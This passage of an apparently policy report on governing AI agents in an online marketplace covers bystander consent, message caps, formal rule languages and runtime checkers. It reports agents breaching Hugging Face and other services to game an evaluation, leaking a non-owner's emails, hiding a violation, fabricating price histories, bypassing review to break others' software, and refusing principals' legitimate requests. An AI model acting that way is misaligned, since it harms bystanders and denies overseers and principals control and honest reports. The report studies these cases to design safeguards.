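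Those details belonged to the agent's own (fictional) owner, but an inbox mostly contains messages from other people. Ash gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that were unrelated to him. He got them by complaining that Ash had breached his privacy and saying that time was short. The senders had agreed to let only the mailbox's owner read their emails.

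A sensible norm would let an agent share information only as needed for the purpose for which the person supplied it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this idea contextual integrity. Under this norm, the kettle agent may give a buyer's address to the courier, because she supplied it to get her kettle delivered, but may not give it to another customer. Forbidding all sharing without the writer's consent would stop the agent from giving the address even to the courier. The norm works well when the purpose is clear, as with a delivery, but badly for a chatty email to a friend, where an agent would do better to ask its principal before showing it to anybody.

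The harm from the Hugging Face breach went well beyond the data. OpenAI was running an internal test of its agents' ability to find and exploit software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents guessed Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and tried to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. On either account, Hugging Face had no part in the test.

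The agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the credentials, bring in outside investigators and report the breach to the police, with staff working around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and review their recent activity. These users were bystanders too, and if 100,000 of them each spent three minutes following that advice, they lost 5,000 hours in total.

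Besides Hugging Face, the agents reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

The old norm that nobody may enter a computer system without its owner's permission covers all this. An agent told to break into systems needs to know whose permission counts. OpenAI could permit an attack on its own machines, but not on anyone else's. Human security testers already work from written permission that lists the systems they may attack, and an agent should have such a list before it starts.

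### Small burdens that add up

Most harm to bystanders will probably be more mundane than this. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes the large volume of AI-written code that Matplotlib's volunteers receive, some pasted in by people and some submitted by agents. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* considers how agents might affect the actuarial profession, which relies on volunteers to write the magazine and administer the exams.

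Suppose a project's volunteers have ten hours a week for reviewing and each submission takes 20 minutes, so they can review 30 a week. Two hundred agents each send one polite, honest submission a week. Reading them all would take about 67 hours. A weekly limit of one submission per agent would not reduce the load, because every agent is already within it.

Derek Parfit described a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what a set of acts does together, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. Some philosophers disagree and say that a few of the individual acts must make a noticeable difference. A host does not have to settle this disagreement, because either view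 supports a limit on the total.

The host can decide which small burdens need a rule by multiplying each one by the number of agents that could impose it. If 1,000 sellers each take ten seconds of a person's attention, that adds up to almost three hours, which few people would put up with. Loading a public web page may use a hundredth of a second of a server's time, or ten seconds for all 1,000 sellers, so it doesn't need a rule. The threshold also depends on how much the recipient can handle. In Shapira and colleagues' study, about ten emails with 10 MB attachments were enough to disable an agent owner's mail server.

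The limit has to apply to what each person receives from all agents combined. Suppose the host allows two unsolicited messages per person per week and divides them equally among the 1,000 sellers. Each seller can then message a given person once every 500 weeks, or nearly ten years. This protects people well but makes the permission almost worthless to sellers.

Charging for messages wastes less. If a person's time is worth £12 an hour, ten seconds of it is worth about 3.3p. At that price the kettle agent's 10,000 messages would cost £333 and bring in £100, so it would not send them. It might still write to the 500 people most likely to want a kettle. If ten of them bought one, it would pay about £17 to make £50. The money should go to the recipients, since their time is being taken. The main objections are that being paid 3.3p isn't the same as agreeing to be messaged, and that a rich seller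 could buy as much of somebody's attention as it liked. A charge therefore works best with a cap. Matplotlib's requirement of human involvement acts a little like a charge, since somebody on the submitting side must also spend time on every submission.

### What counts as consent

Under an opt-out rule, agents may write to anyone who hasn't told them to stop. If people had to refuse each seller separately, refusing 1,000 sellers at ten seconds each would take as long as reading their messages. A single refusal that binds every seller fixes this, but only for people who know the option exists. People without an account are the least likely to know about it, and they have nowhere to register a refusal.

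An opt-in rule protects bystanders without any effort on their part. It blocks some welcome messages, such as those to the twenty strangers who bought a kettle. But 499 out of 500 recipients did not buy one, so opt-in is the better default for advertising. The host should exempt replies to questions, news about an order and safety warnings. Consent should also be specific. Someone who ticks a box to hear about kettles has not agreed to hear about garden chairs or to have her name passed to other sellers.

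An agent should not decide for itself whether bystanders have consented. In the Zurich experiment, a prompt falsely told the model that the Reddit users had given informed consent, and the model had no way to check. If the host keeps a record of consent that agents can read but not change, a deployer's assurance no longer matters.

Whether a platform can consent on behalf of its users depends on what it is agreeing to. The marketplace owns its servers and can let agents use them. A platform that hosts an open forum can also agree to let strangers argue with its members, since they joined for that. Reddit's users had accepted arguments with strangers, but not comments from invented trauma survivors or a program that worked out their politics. A sentence deep in the terms of service would not have changed that, because hardly anyone would have read it. A fair rule is that a platform's agreement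 counts for its users only if they could see a plain description of the practice when they joined and can turn it off without leaving, and that it never counts for people who have no account.

The duty to disclose raises fewer problems. An agent should state that it is an AI in its first message to anyone and whenever somebody asks. Disclosure is polite, and it also helps people judge whether they are in danger. Shambaugh knew that an agent had written the attack on him, so he did not take it for the work of an obsessive person who might come after him. Somebody without his experience could well have been frightened.

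Disclosure also makes it easier to turn agents away, as Matplotlib did, and some readers thought the project should have judged the code on its merits. Little was lost in that case, because the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, and the task was meant to teach beginners. Elsewhere, useful work will sometimes be rejected because an AI did it. That gives agents a reason to hide what they are, so a host can't leave disclosure up to them. Disclosing that a message comes from an AI doesn't identify the AI's owner, and tracing the owner takes further rules.

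### Would strict consent forbid ordinary life?

People often contact strangers who haven't agreed to it in advance. Job applicants write to employers, journalists write to witnesses, and a tenant may write to the author of a book on damp. The kettle agent does the same when it emails a factory to ask for a price. A rule that required consent before any contact would also forbid asking for consent, because asking is a form of contact.

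Part of the answer is that many people have already invited contact. A factory that publishes a sales address invites enquiries from buyers, and an open-source project that accepts contributions invites code on its posted terms. Agents can rely on such invitations as long as they keep to the terms. But this does not help the tenant, since the author may never have invited letters.

Defenders of strict rules point out that people tolerate letters from strangers because writing them takes effort. Someone who writes twenty letters a day would need 500 days to reach 10,000 people. An agent can reach that many in an afternoon, so the reason for tolerating such letters no longer holds.

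This is a good argument for limiting the number of messages, but a weaker one for requiring consent. A tenant who finds typing painful, or who writes poor English, may need an agent to send a single letter that others would write unaided. Forbidding that letter would burden her and barely protect the author. The host could instead let each principal's agents send, say, five unsolicited personal messages a day. Each message would have to disclose that an AI wrote it and give a reason for writing to that person, and the agent could not follow up without a reply. Advertising would stay under the opt-in rule. With 1,000 principals, this still allows 5,000 messages a day, which could all go to one well-known reviewer, so the host must also keep the cap on what each person receives.

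The objection is much weaker against the other consent rules. No ordinary errand requires an agent to pass on a stranger's medical details or log in to a stranger's server. The harm from those actions is also hard to undo, whereas a person can delete an unwanted email in seconds. Consent rules can therefore be strict for private data and computers and looser for a single honest message.

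## Writing the rules down

A marketplace's norm is that an agent must not message people who have not opted in. Ana opts in to messages about kettles in March and opts out in May. In June, the kettle agent sends her an advertisement. The agent could argue that it complied, because Ana did opt in once. The host never meant to allow such messages, but the wording doesn't rule them out.

A host can write a norm as ordinary prose, a sentence with fixed parts, a logical formula or a program. The more formal versions leave less room for argument, but fewer of the people they affect can read them.

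### Plain language

Most agents now receive their norms as prose. Researchers on multi-agent systems used to write norms in formal logic so they could prove things about them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes how language-model agents instead get written instructions that work more like principles. Some developers train their models on long constitutions of this kind. The shop owner, the agent and Ana can all read the same sentence. Prose can also cover cases that nobody listed. If the kettle agent leaves Ana a voicemail, any reader will see that it has messaged her, even if the host was thinking only of email.

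One line is too short, though. A more usable version would be:

> An agent must not send advertising to anyone who is not opted in at the time of sending. Each opt-in covers only one kind of product. Replies to questions, news about an order and safety warnings are not advertising. If the agent cannot read the consent record, it must not send advertising.

The last sentence covers a failure that is easy to forget, and without it every agent would have to guess.

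An agent may break a rule even when the rule is clearly written. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested customer service agents under a policy that refunds may go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. One simulated customer had paid by credit card but demanded the refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and still tried to send the refund to the PayPal account. Newer models may do better, but a host that relies on written rules alone will find out about a violation only when somebody reads the transcript or complains.

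### The institutional grammar

In 1995, Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed a way to break any rule into the same few parts. Later versions of their institutional grammar have six:

| Part | Meaning | In the opt-in norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who the rule applies to | Every seller agent |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not | Must not |
| Aim | The action | Send |
| Object | What or whom the action affects | Advertising, to a person |
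| Condition | When or where the rule applies | The person is not opted in for that kind of product |
| Or else | What follows a violation | The host suspends the seller's messaging for seven days |

The table mainly helps by making gaps visible. A drafter who fills it in will notice that the prose version above has no "or else".

The "or else" part of a rule can itself be a complete rule, with its own actor and action. *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) gives the example of a rule that the owners of a wastewater plant must submit a maintenance plan within a year, or else the responsible department will suspend the plant's licence. In the marketplace, the "or else" likewise gives the host a duty that it can fail to perform.

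*People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) lists what Ostrom required of a genuine "or else", the part of a statement that threatens a sanction. The threat must come from a collective decision, another rule or norm must back it, and there must be some provision for monitoring. The complaints system in Vending-Bench Arena would not meet these requirements. In Ostrom's grammar, a statement with an "or else" is a rule, and one without it is a norm, such as "if you use the microwave, you must clean up your own mess". This report uses "norm" for both.

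The grammar has a separate pattern for definitions, called constitutive statements. Siddiki and colleagues cite a regulation that defines "effluent" as water that flows out of a treatment process. The marketplace could settle Ana's case by adding that "opted in" means that a person has chosen a kind of product in her settings and has not since withdrawn that choice.

But the parts still contain ordinary words, so "advertising" is still as vague. People also don't naturally express norms this way. When Watkins and Westphal interviewed 76 people involved in restoring oak woodland around Chicago, the interviewees told stories about how things got done, and the researchers had to reconstruct the rules by hand. A host that wants to know which norms its sellers already follow should ask them for such stories and work out the rules itself.

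### Deontic and temporal logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It needs only one basic operator. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, the other two follow:

forbidden(p) = O(not p)

permitted(p) = not O(not p)

An action is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. O(not p) and p can both be true, which is how the logic represents a violation, such as when the agent ought not to have messaged Ana but did.

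In its basic form, this logic has no way to express the order of events, and Ana's case depends on that order. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "since" that apply to a sequence of events. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, it has become the dominant language for specifying checks on language-model agents. In temporal logic, the opt-in norm is:

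always ( messages(a, p) → ( not withdraws(p) since opts_in(p) ) )

In words, whenever an agent a messages a person p, that person has opted in and has not withdrawn since. "X since Y" is true at a given step if Y happened at that step or earlier and X has held at every step after it. Here is a short log to check:

| Step | Event | Ana's consent | Ben's consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana opts in | Yes | No | |
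| 2 | Agent messages Ana | Yes | No | Complies |
| 3 | Ana withdraws | No | No | |
| 4 | Ben opts in | No | Yes | |
| 5 | Agent messages Ana | No | Yes | Violation |
| 6 | Agent messages Ben | No | Yes | Complies |
| 7 | Ana opts in again | Yes | Yes | |

At step 2, Ana has opted in and not withdrawn, so the part in brackets is true. At step 5, it is false, because she withdrew at step 3 and has not opted in again since. Because of "always", one failure makes the formula false for the whole log, even though Ana opts in again later.

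A program doesn't need to reread the log for every message. It can store one yes or no per person and update it at each step:

consent now = opts in now, or (consent before and no withdrawal now)

Everyone who applies the formula to this log will get the same answer, which prose can't guarantee. But few people who run kettle shops could read the formula, and it doesn't cover what happens after a violation. It also gets longer with each exemption and each kind of product.

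This kind of logic is also bad at counting. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that the logic cannot directly express a rate over a moving period because it has no arithmetic. A weekly cap on the unsolicited messages Ana receives from all agents together would need a clumsy workaround or a language that supports counting.

### Rules that run as software

Marc Esteva, Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra developed electronic institutions around 2000, with fish auctions as an early model. An electronic institution is software that stands between agents and controls how they can interact. Its designers divide the interaction into scenes, such as admission, bidding and payment. They give each agent a role and list the messages each role may send in each scene. In AMELI, a system that Esteva and colleagues published in 2004, every agent had to communicate through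 a "governor", a program that passed on only permitted messages. These controls don't depend on how an agent works inside, so the same institution could admit agents of any design.

In the marketplace, kettle advertising could be a scene that Ana enters by opting in and leaves by withdrawing. Sellers could advertise only to people in the scene. However, the designers must foresee every legitimate message. This is easy for an auction, where agents mostly bid, but much harder for a chat where a customer may ask anything about a kettle.

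Newer systems for language-model agents usually check actions instead of whole conversations. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The opt-in norm would look roughly like this:

```
rule @opt_in
trigger SendAdvert
check !is_opted_in
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to send an advertisement, the program looks up the recipient and stops the message if she has not opted in. The program thus regiments the norm instead of leaving the host to enforce it. AgentSpec can also prompt the agent's user to approve an action. That works for a bank transfer, but here the user is the kettle shop, which cannot consent on Ana's behalf.

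Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, handles rules about order, such as requiring an agent to confirm who a customer is before opening her order. It records the agent's actions and checks each new action against that record. If the action would break a rule, the model has to produce a different one. In simulated retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed also rose by three to five percentage points, though the measure counted only tasks completed within the policy, which makes the rise less surprising.

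These checkers run in the deployer's software, so a host can't easily tell whether a seller has installed one. The host can run the same check in its own message system, but not on the kettle agent's outside email account.

A simple yes-or-no check also cannot attach a duty to the permission it grants. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that can. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of information security. The checker allows the installation, sets a deadline for the notice and alerts someone if the agent misses it. It can also grant a dispensation, which releases an agent from a duty. Each check took under 10 milliseconds in early measurements, but the evidence that the approach works comes from examples rather than a trial. No checker can force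 an agent to perform a duty, although the host can sometimes perform it instead, for instance by sending the notice automatically.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used software to enforce norms written in the grammar. In its simulated market, two firms run by language models repeatedly decide how much of two products to make, and they tend to divide the market between them. The researchers wrote norms against this in the six-part grammar, and a program turned each "or else" into a step on a scale of penalties from warning to fine to suspension. In 90 runs of each arrangement, severe collusion occurred 50% of the time without rules and 5.6% of the time with the full system. A written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. The grammar may have contributed little to the improvement, because the full system also fined the firms and sent them notices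 about their standing.

Hosts should not copy the wording of the researchers' main rule, which requires firms to choose quantities independently if the program has detected evidence of collusion. Read literally, the rule places no such duty on firms that have not been caught. The researchers meant detection only as a trigger for the response, so a host should state that trigger separately from when the duty applies.

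### Commitments

A host's norms are poorly suited to deals agents make among themselves. Munindar Singh's 1999 paper on commitments in multi-agent systems treats a promise as a record with a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, who can claim it. The debtor can fulfil the commitment, cancel it or hand it to another agent. The creditor can release the debtor or transfer the claim. If two sellers agree to share a delivery van, the host can track the commitment through their messages without knowing what either agent intends. It can then add a general norm, such as a week's notice before cancelling.

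The opt-in norm can take this form too. Each seller owes each person silence, and Ana releases kettle sellers from that duty when she opts in. Unlike the temporal formula, this version shows whom a violation wrongs and who can waive the duty. But commitments usually begin with something the debtor says, and no seller has promised Ana anything, so the host would have to make the promise a condition of entry.

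### Vague words

A programmer can easily write "always, if an agent publishes a listing, the listing is not misleading" as a formula, but a person or a model still has to judge what is misleading. The rule language in *RvLLM* (2025) requires a plain-language description of every term, so people can at least find the definition and dispute it.

A host can often replace a vague word in a rule with something easier to check. Suppose a listing promises that a kettle "boils in 90 seconds", which is true of one cup, but the kettle holds eight. The host could require any claim about speed to state the amount of water. That rule would catch this listing, but it would also catch an honest seller who forgot the figure, and it would miss a misleading claim that a kettle is quiet. It is better to write narrow rules for common tricks and keep a general ban on misleading claims, with a few worked examples,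 for everything else.

Words for categories are easier. In Joshi and colleagues' system, a ban on reading protected health information automatically covers a child's cancer record, because the system classifies that record as a type of protected health information. A marketplace rule on heating appliances could cover new kettles in the same way. But nobody can list all misleading claims in advance.

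### Norms that conflict

Suppose the host requires sellers to warn every buyer of a dangerous fault but forgets to exempt warnings from the opt-in norm. Ben owns a kettle that could electrocute him, and he has not opted in, so the agent is obliged both to message him and not to message him. Standard deontic logic rules out such a pair with an axiom called "No Conflicts", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* discusses. Under that axiom the rulebook contradicts itself, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Real rulebooks often contain conflicts, so the axiom describes them badly, but a drafter can use it to check for conflicts before publishing.

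When there are few norms, the simplest way to resolve conflicts between them is to write exceptions. Twenty norms make 190 pairs that might conflict, so a longer rulebook also needs rules for which norm takes priority. Lawyers often prefer the later rule to the earlier one and the specific rule to the general one. These two principles can conflict when a new general rule contradicts an old specific one.

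Joshi and colleagues let the drafter state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a company forbids agents to export regulated data, but a higher-ranking rule permits it for agents with a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. The marketplace could similarly let safety warnings override the opt-in norm, provided the host's safety team has signed them. Without the signature requirement, some sellers would label their advertisements as safety warnings.

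### What an agent must do after a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies when someone has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". Such duties are surprisingly hard to express in basic deontic logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle that also works for the marketplace:

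1. The agent ought not to message Ana.
2. It ought to be that if the agent does not message Ana, it does not apologise to her.
3. If the agent messages Ana, it ought to apologise to her.
4. The agent messages Ana.

All four seem reasonable together, but the first two imply that the agent ought not to apologise, and the last two imply that it ought to. Under the No Conflicts axiom, the rulebook becomes contradictory just because an agent broke a rule.

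One family of solutions makes duties depend on time. Until the agent messages Ana, it ought neither to message her nor to apologise. Once it has sent the message, it can no longer comply with the duty not to message her, and it ought to make amends. The duty to make amends needs a deadline, because without one no log could prove that the agent had failed to do it. The agent might still do it later.

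An apology would also be another message to someone who has not opted in. A better rule would require the agent to report its mistake to the host and take Ana off its list within an hour, and would forbid it to alter its records. One agent in AISI's tests hid what it had done instead of reporting it. If an agent's rules only list what it must not do, it has no guidance after it breaks one.

### Loopholes

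The formula forbids an agent to message Ana, but the kettle agent might get around it by hiring another agent to message her or by mentioning her in a public post. Translating a policy into a formal rule can also change what it allows. Kamath and colleagues' refund policy allows payment to an existing gift card, but their formal version accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. Unless another part of the system checks whose card it is, a thief could send the refund to his own. A second policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the sample rule recognises only email. These rules are illustrations, but they show that 100% compliance with a formal rule does not guarantee 100% compliance with the policy behind it.

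Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate written policies into formal rules, which would save hosts a lot of work. But someone should check those rules. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write safety rules for simulated household robots, about 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

The host also has to decide which version is binding when the prose and the program disagree. If the program is binding, agents may exploit any gap until the host closes it. If the prose is binding, the host can punish a seller whose agent passed every check. A fair compromise is to let the host order such a seller to stop, but not punish it for what it has already done. Once the host has announced the correction, it can sanction anyone who does the same thing.

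### Facts that nobody can observe

Ana might tell the shop's owner in person that she would like to hear about kettles. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) describes two competing views of consent, one that treats it as a choice in someone's mind and another that treats it as an act of communication that gives another party a power. A host can work only with the second, and only when the act leaves a record. It should therefore base the norm on the consent record, even though the kettle agent must then wait for Ana to tick the box.

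Norms about intentions also need to be rewritten as rules the host can check. To enforce a ban on knowingly false claims against rivals, the host would have to prove what an agent knew. It can instead require evidence with every claim, such as a photograph and the order number of a test purchase. An agent that files a claim without this evidence breaks the norm, whatever it believed. However, a small shop that can't afford the test purchase may be unable to report a rival's counterfeit product.

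### Who writes the rules

The host usually writes the rules, and it has interests of its own. If it takes 10% of each sale, it earns £60 from the twenty £30 kettles that the kettle agent sold by messaging strangers, and it loses nothing itself from the 28 hours those strangers lost.

Watkins and Westphal distinguish three levels of rules. The opt-in norm is an operational rule because it governs everyday actions. A decision to exempt safety warnings from it is made at the collective-choice level, where people decide what the operational rules will be. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in those decisions. Bystanders are most at risk at this level, because operational rules made without them are likely to favour the people who made them.

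Murukannaiah and colleagues make a related distinction between principals, who act in a system, and other stakeholders, who only have an interest in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally is not. They suggest that stakeholders should negotiate over complete sets of rules. Each party can accept a proposed set, reject it or make a counteroffer. This is a research proposal, and they do not report a trial.

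They also doubt that surveys are much use, because people's answers to hypothetical moral questions predict their behavior poorly. They would rather learn from what people do. A host can see how many of its users opt in and how many soon withdraw, but people without accounts leave no such record, so the host has to ask them.

Sellers would probably dominate an open consultation, because each may have £100 at stake in a single campaign, while each stranger has only ten seconds at stake. The host could instead pay twenty randomly chosen members of the public, including some without accounts, to review draft rules. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, warns that a system designed around one moral doctrine may impose it on people who disagree, which is a reason to choose a varied panel. Its members may know little about selling kettles and could block something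 useful. Letting them send a rule back only once, with reasons that the host must answer in public, would limit that risk. Groups that suffer repeated harm, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, could have permanent seats.

Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems support wider participation in rule-making. In the arrangements that lasted, most people affected by the rules could help to change them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that Pitt and colleagues have since implemented her principles in software. But Ostrom mostly studied people who used the shared resource. Bystanders do not use the marketplace, so they will have a say only if the host gives them one.

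Some protections should also be hard to change. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for societies of agents across the internet, separates everyday rules from basic commitments that determine which rules are allowed. The marketplace could let sellers vote on the details of the opt-in norm, but not on whether to remove its protection from people who have no vote. The host must publish the rules where visiting agents will find them, as websites do with robots.txt files.

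### Choosing a form

A host should publish every norm in plain language so that principals and bystanders can read it. Most norms also need a second form:

| Kind of norm | Example | Best form besides plain language | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that depends on recorded events | No advertising without a current opt-in | Temporal formula, run by a checker | Covers only what the log records |
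| Limit on a total | Two unsolicited messages per person per week | Program that counts | Needs data on all agents together |
| Duty to act | Report a mistaken message within an hour | Grammar with an "or else", plus a timed check | A checker cannot make the agent act |
| Deal between agents | A week's notice before leaving a shared van | Commitment | Misses promises made off the platform |
| Ban that needs judgement | No misleading listings | Worked examples and a few narrow rules | Judges may disagree |
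| Definition | What "opted in" means | Constitutive statement | May contain vague words of its own |
| Priority between norms | Signed safety warnings outrank the opt-in norm | Ranking in the policy checker | Someone must decide who can sign |
| Rule about changing rules | Who reviews a draft | Grammar, at the constitutional level | The host may ignore it |

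## Getting agents to follow the rules

A marketplace host can publish good norms but may be unable to make sellers' agents follow them. An agent's developer can train it to treat rivals and bystanders well, its deployer can write the norms into its instructions, or the agent can infer them from what other agents do and what the host punishes. The host doesn't directly control any of these, but it can require certain instructions as a condition of entry, and it decides how much newcomers can see of other sellers' conduct.

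### What developers train models to do

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, which it also uses to train them. Under the constitution, Claude should act on instructions from its "principals" and also give weight to other people's interests. The principals include Anthropic, the companies that build on its models and the users who talk to them. The kettle shop and a customer who opens a chat with its agent would therefore both be principals, but a rival's agent or a stranger who gets an unwanted message would not.

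Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing its interests. It should be courteous to other people's agents as long as they are courteous too, but it doesn't have to obey them and may treat them with suspicion if they turn hostile. If Claude is selling kettles and a rival's agent emails it an instruction to withdraw its listings, Claude should treat the email as information about the rival. Anthropic wants Claude to keep the same core values with AI systems as with people in the same role, so inventing a quote to deceive a rival's agent would be wrong even if no human read it.

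Less of this helps with the opt-in norm. Anthropic tells Claude to follow a company's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and to demand more justification as the possible harm grows. An instruction to message everyone who bought a toaster last year has an obvious business reason and does each recipient very little harm, so a well-trained agent could easily send those messages unless somebody told it about the norm.

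Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because it thinks that training a model on a narrow rule can change its character in unexpected ways. It acknowledges that rules make violations easier to identify, and that they work better where a lack of firm commitments would encourage others to manipulate the model. That seems to be true of a marketplace with 1,000 competing sellers. But in its passage on other people's agents, Anthropic leaves Claude to judge how to handle false reports, shared resources and price agreements. It expects to publish more detailed guidance for settings with many agents.

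OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), its core is a chain of command that settles which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects on the real world. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) warns that a third party may mislead an agent, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a website. It also warns against spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention third parties or other agents.

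Both companies therefore want their models to resist commands from outsiders, but they describe harm to outsiders differently. Anthropic asks Claude to care about people it doesn't work for, while OpenAI warns about damaging information in a list of mistakes an agent might make during a task, next to wrong medication doses. The difference could matter to someone like Scott Shambaugh, because an attack built from accurate facts would not be a mistake of this kind. Neither company's passage covers what an agent may do to win sales from a competitor.

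Training clearly changes conduct, though not always as the developer hoped. Ye and Steinhardt found that extra training on bad advice made a model break unrelated norms more often. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, had 13 models represent someone against another party, for example by selling a used car without revealing the lowest price the owner would accept. Nine models failed in at most about 20% of cases. Three failed in 54% to 75%, almost always because they refused things their own principal legitimately wanted. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was in the better group and its later Qwen3.5-27B in the worse one, so the details of each release's training seem to matter more than which company did it. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that make calls of this kind.)

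These were mostly failures towards the principal. But agents can also break the rules when dealing with outsiders. In the Vending-Bench games, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories when it bargained with suppliers, even though Anthropic asks it to be honest in negotiations. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not match its constitution. A clean test of the constitution would compare two copies of a model, one trained with it and one without. Until somebody publishes such a test, a host should treat a developer's written standards as a statement of intent.

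### What instructions can and cannot do

Deployers can add a norm to an agent's instructions in minutes, but whom the norm binds matters a great deal. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put pairs of agents in a shared code repository. Each agent had its own task and owned some of the files, and the software stopped it from editing the rest. If it needed a change to one of those, its instructions were to ask a reviewer, who approved only changes that would not hurt an absent third team.

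After two warm-up tasks, the researchers made the reviewer unavailable for the next ten. The file's owner could still make the change for the other agent, which the researchers call a favour. This breaks no file permission, but it skips the review. On some tasks, the obvious change would break the absent team's software, but there was always a harmless alternative. Nobody told the agents to help each other or rewarded them for it.

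The four models did favours on 47% of the tasks, and 44% of the favours on risky tasks broke the absent team's software. Owners explicitly refused 1.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did favours most often, on about 70% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did them on 29%, and at most 1.4% of its favours on risky tasks caused harm, compared with 25% to 75% for GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

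Claude's low harm rate is what one would expect from a model trained to consider outsiders, but it is little evidence that Claude respects the procedure. In a second test, based on real open-source projects, Claude did favours on 89% of tasks, slightly more than any other model. So a host that requires review can't assume that a considerate agent will wait for it.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Luna additional instructions, with 20 runs of each version:

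| Added instruction | Tasks with a favour | Risky favours that did harm | Requester's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Do only your own task | 0% | None occurred | 0% |

The instruction about requests stopped agents from asking each other for help. But both agents could read the messages to the reviewer, and the file's owner often volunteered to help. Favours fell by 29%, and those that remained were as dangerous as before. The own-task instruction worked because it applied to the agent that makes the harmful change.

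The general form of this limit is simple. If W is the set of files an agent's action would change, and T is the set its own task requires it to change, then:

the action is permitted only if W is contained in T

Limiting agents to changes that a reviewer approves or that serve their own tasks prevents all harmful changes only if both of these kinds of change are harmless. But an agent can do harm while working entirely within its own task, as when a kettle agent files false claims against rivals.

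Norms that limit what an agent may do for other agents suit resources that several sellers share. Suppose a toaster shop, a kettle shop and a garden chair shop share a delivery van, and the toaster shop's agent keeps the timetable. The kettle shop's agent wants an earlier slot, but the host's reviewer is offline. If the norm only requires agents to send requests to the reviewer, the toaster shop's agent might still read the request and move the slot, causing the garden chair shop to miss the van. A norm that lets the toaster shop's agent change the timetable only for its own deliveries would prevent this.

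The last column of the table shows that, with the reviewer away and favours forbidden, the agent that needed help completed none of its tasks. That is arguably how a review requirement ought to work, but shops that lose a day's deliveries every time the reviewer goes offline will soon want the norm removed. A host should adopt such a limit only if it can also keep the review running.

Choudhury and colleagues tried two gentler measures on a set of tasks that were all risky. Without either, favours did harm on about 34% of the tasks. Penalising agents for harming the absent team cut that to 17%, but the share of tasks that requesters completed also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling agents afterwards exactly which of their changes had broken something cut harm to 18%, and requesters completed 83.5% of their tasks. Feedback seems the better choice where harm is quickly reversible, as with broken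 software that someone can restore, but it would be a poor way to protect Ana's medical records because it comes after the harm.

Agents also stopped doing favours when they had little time. Reducing the owner's turns per task from 15 to four cut favours from 86% to zero. But when the researchers told owners to help where possible, favours returned to 87% with the same four turns. A deployer could accidentally bring favours back by adding a line about helping other agents, so the norm should explicitly take priority over any general instruction to be helpful.

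### Recognising a harm and doing it anyway

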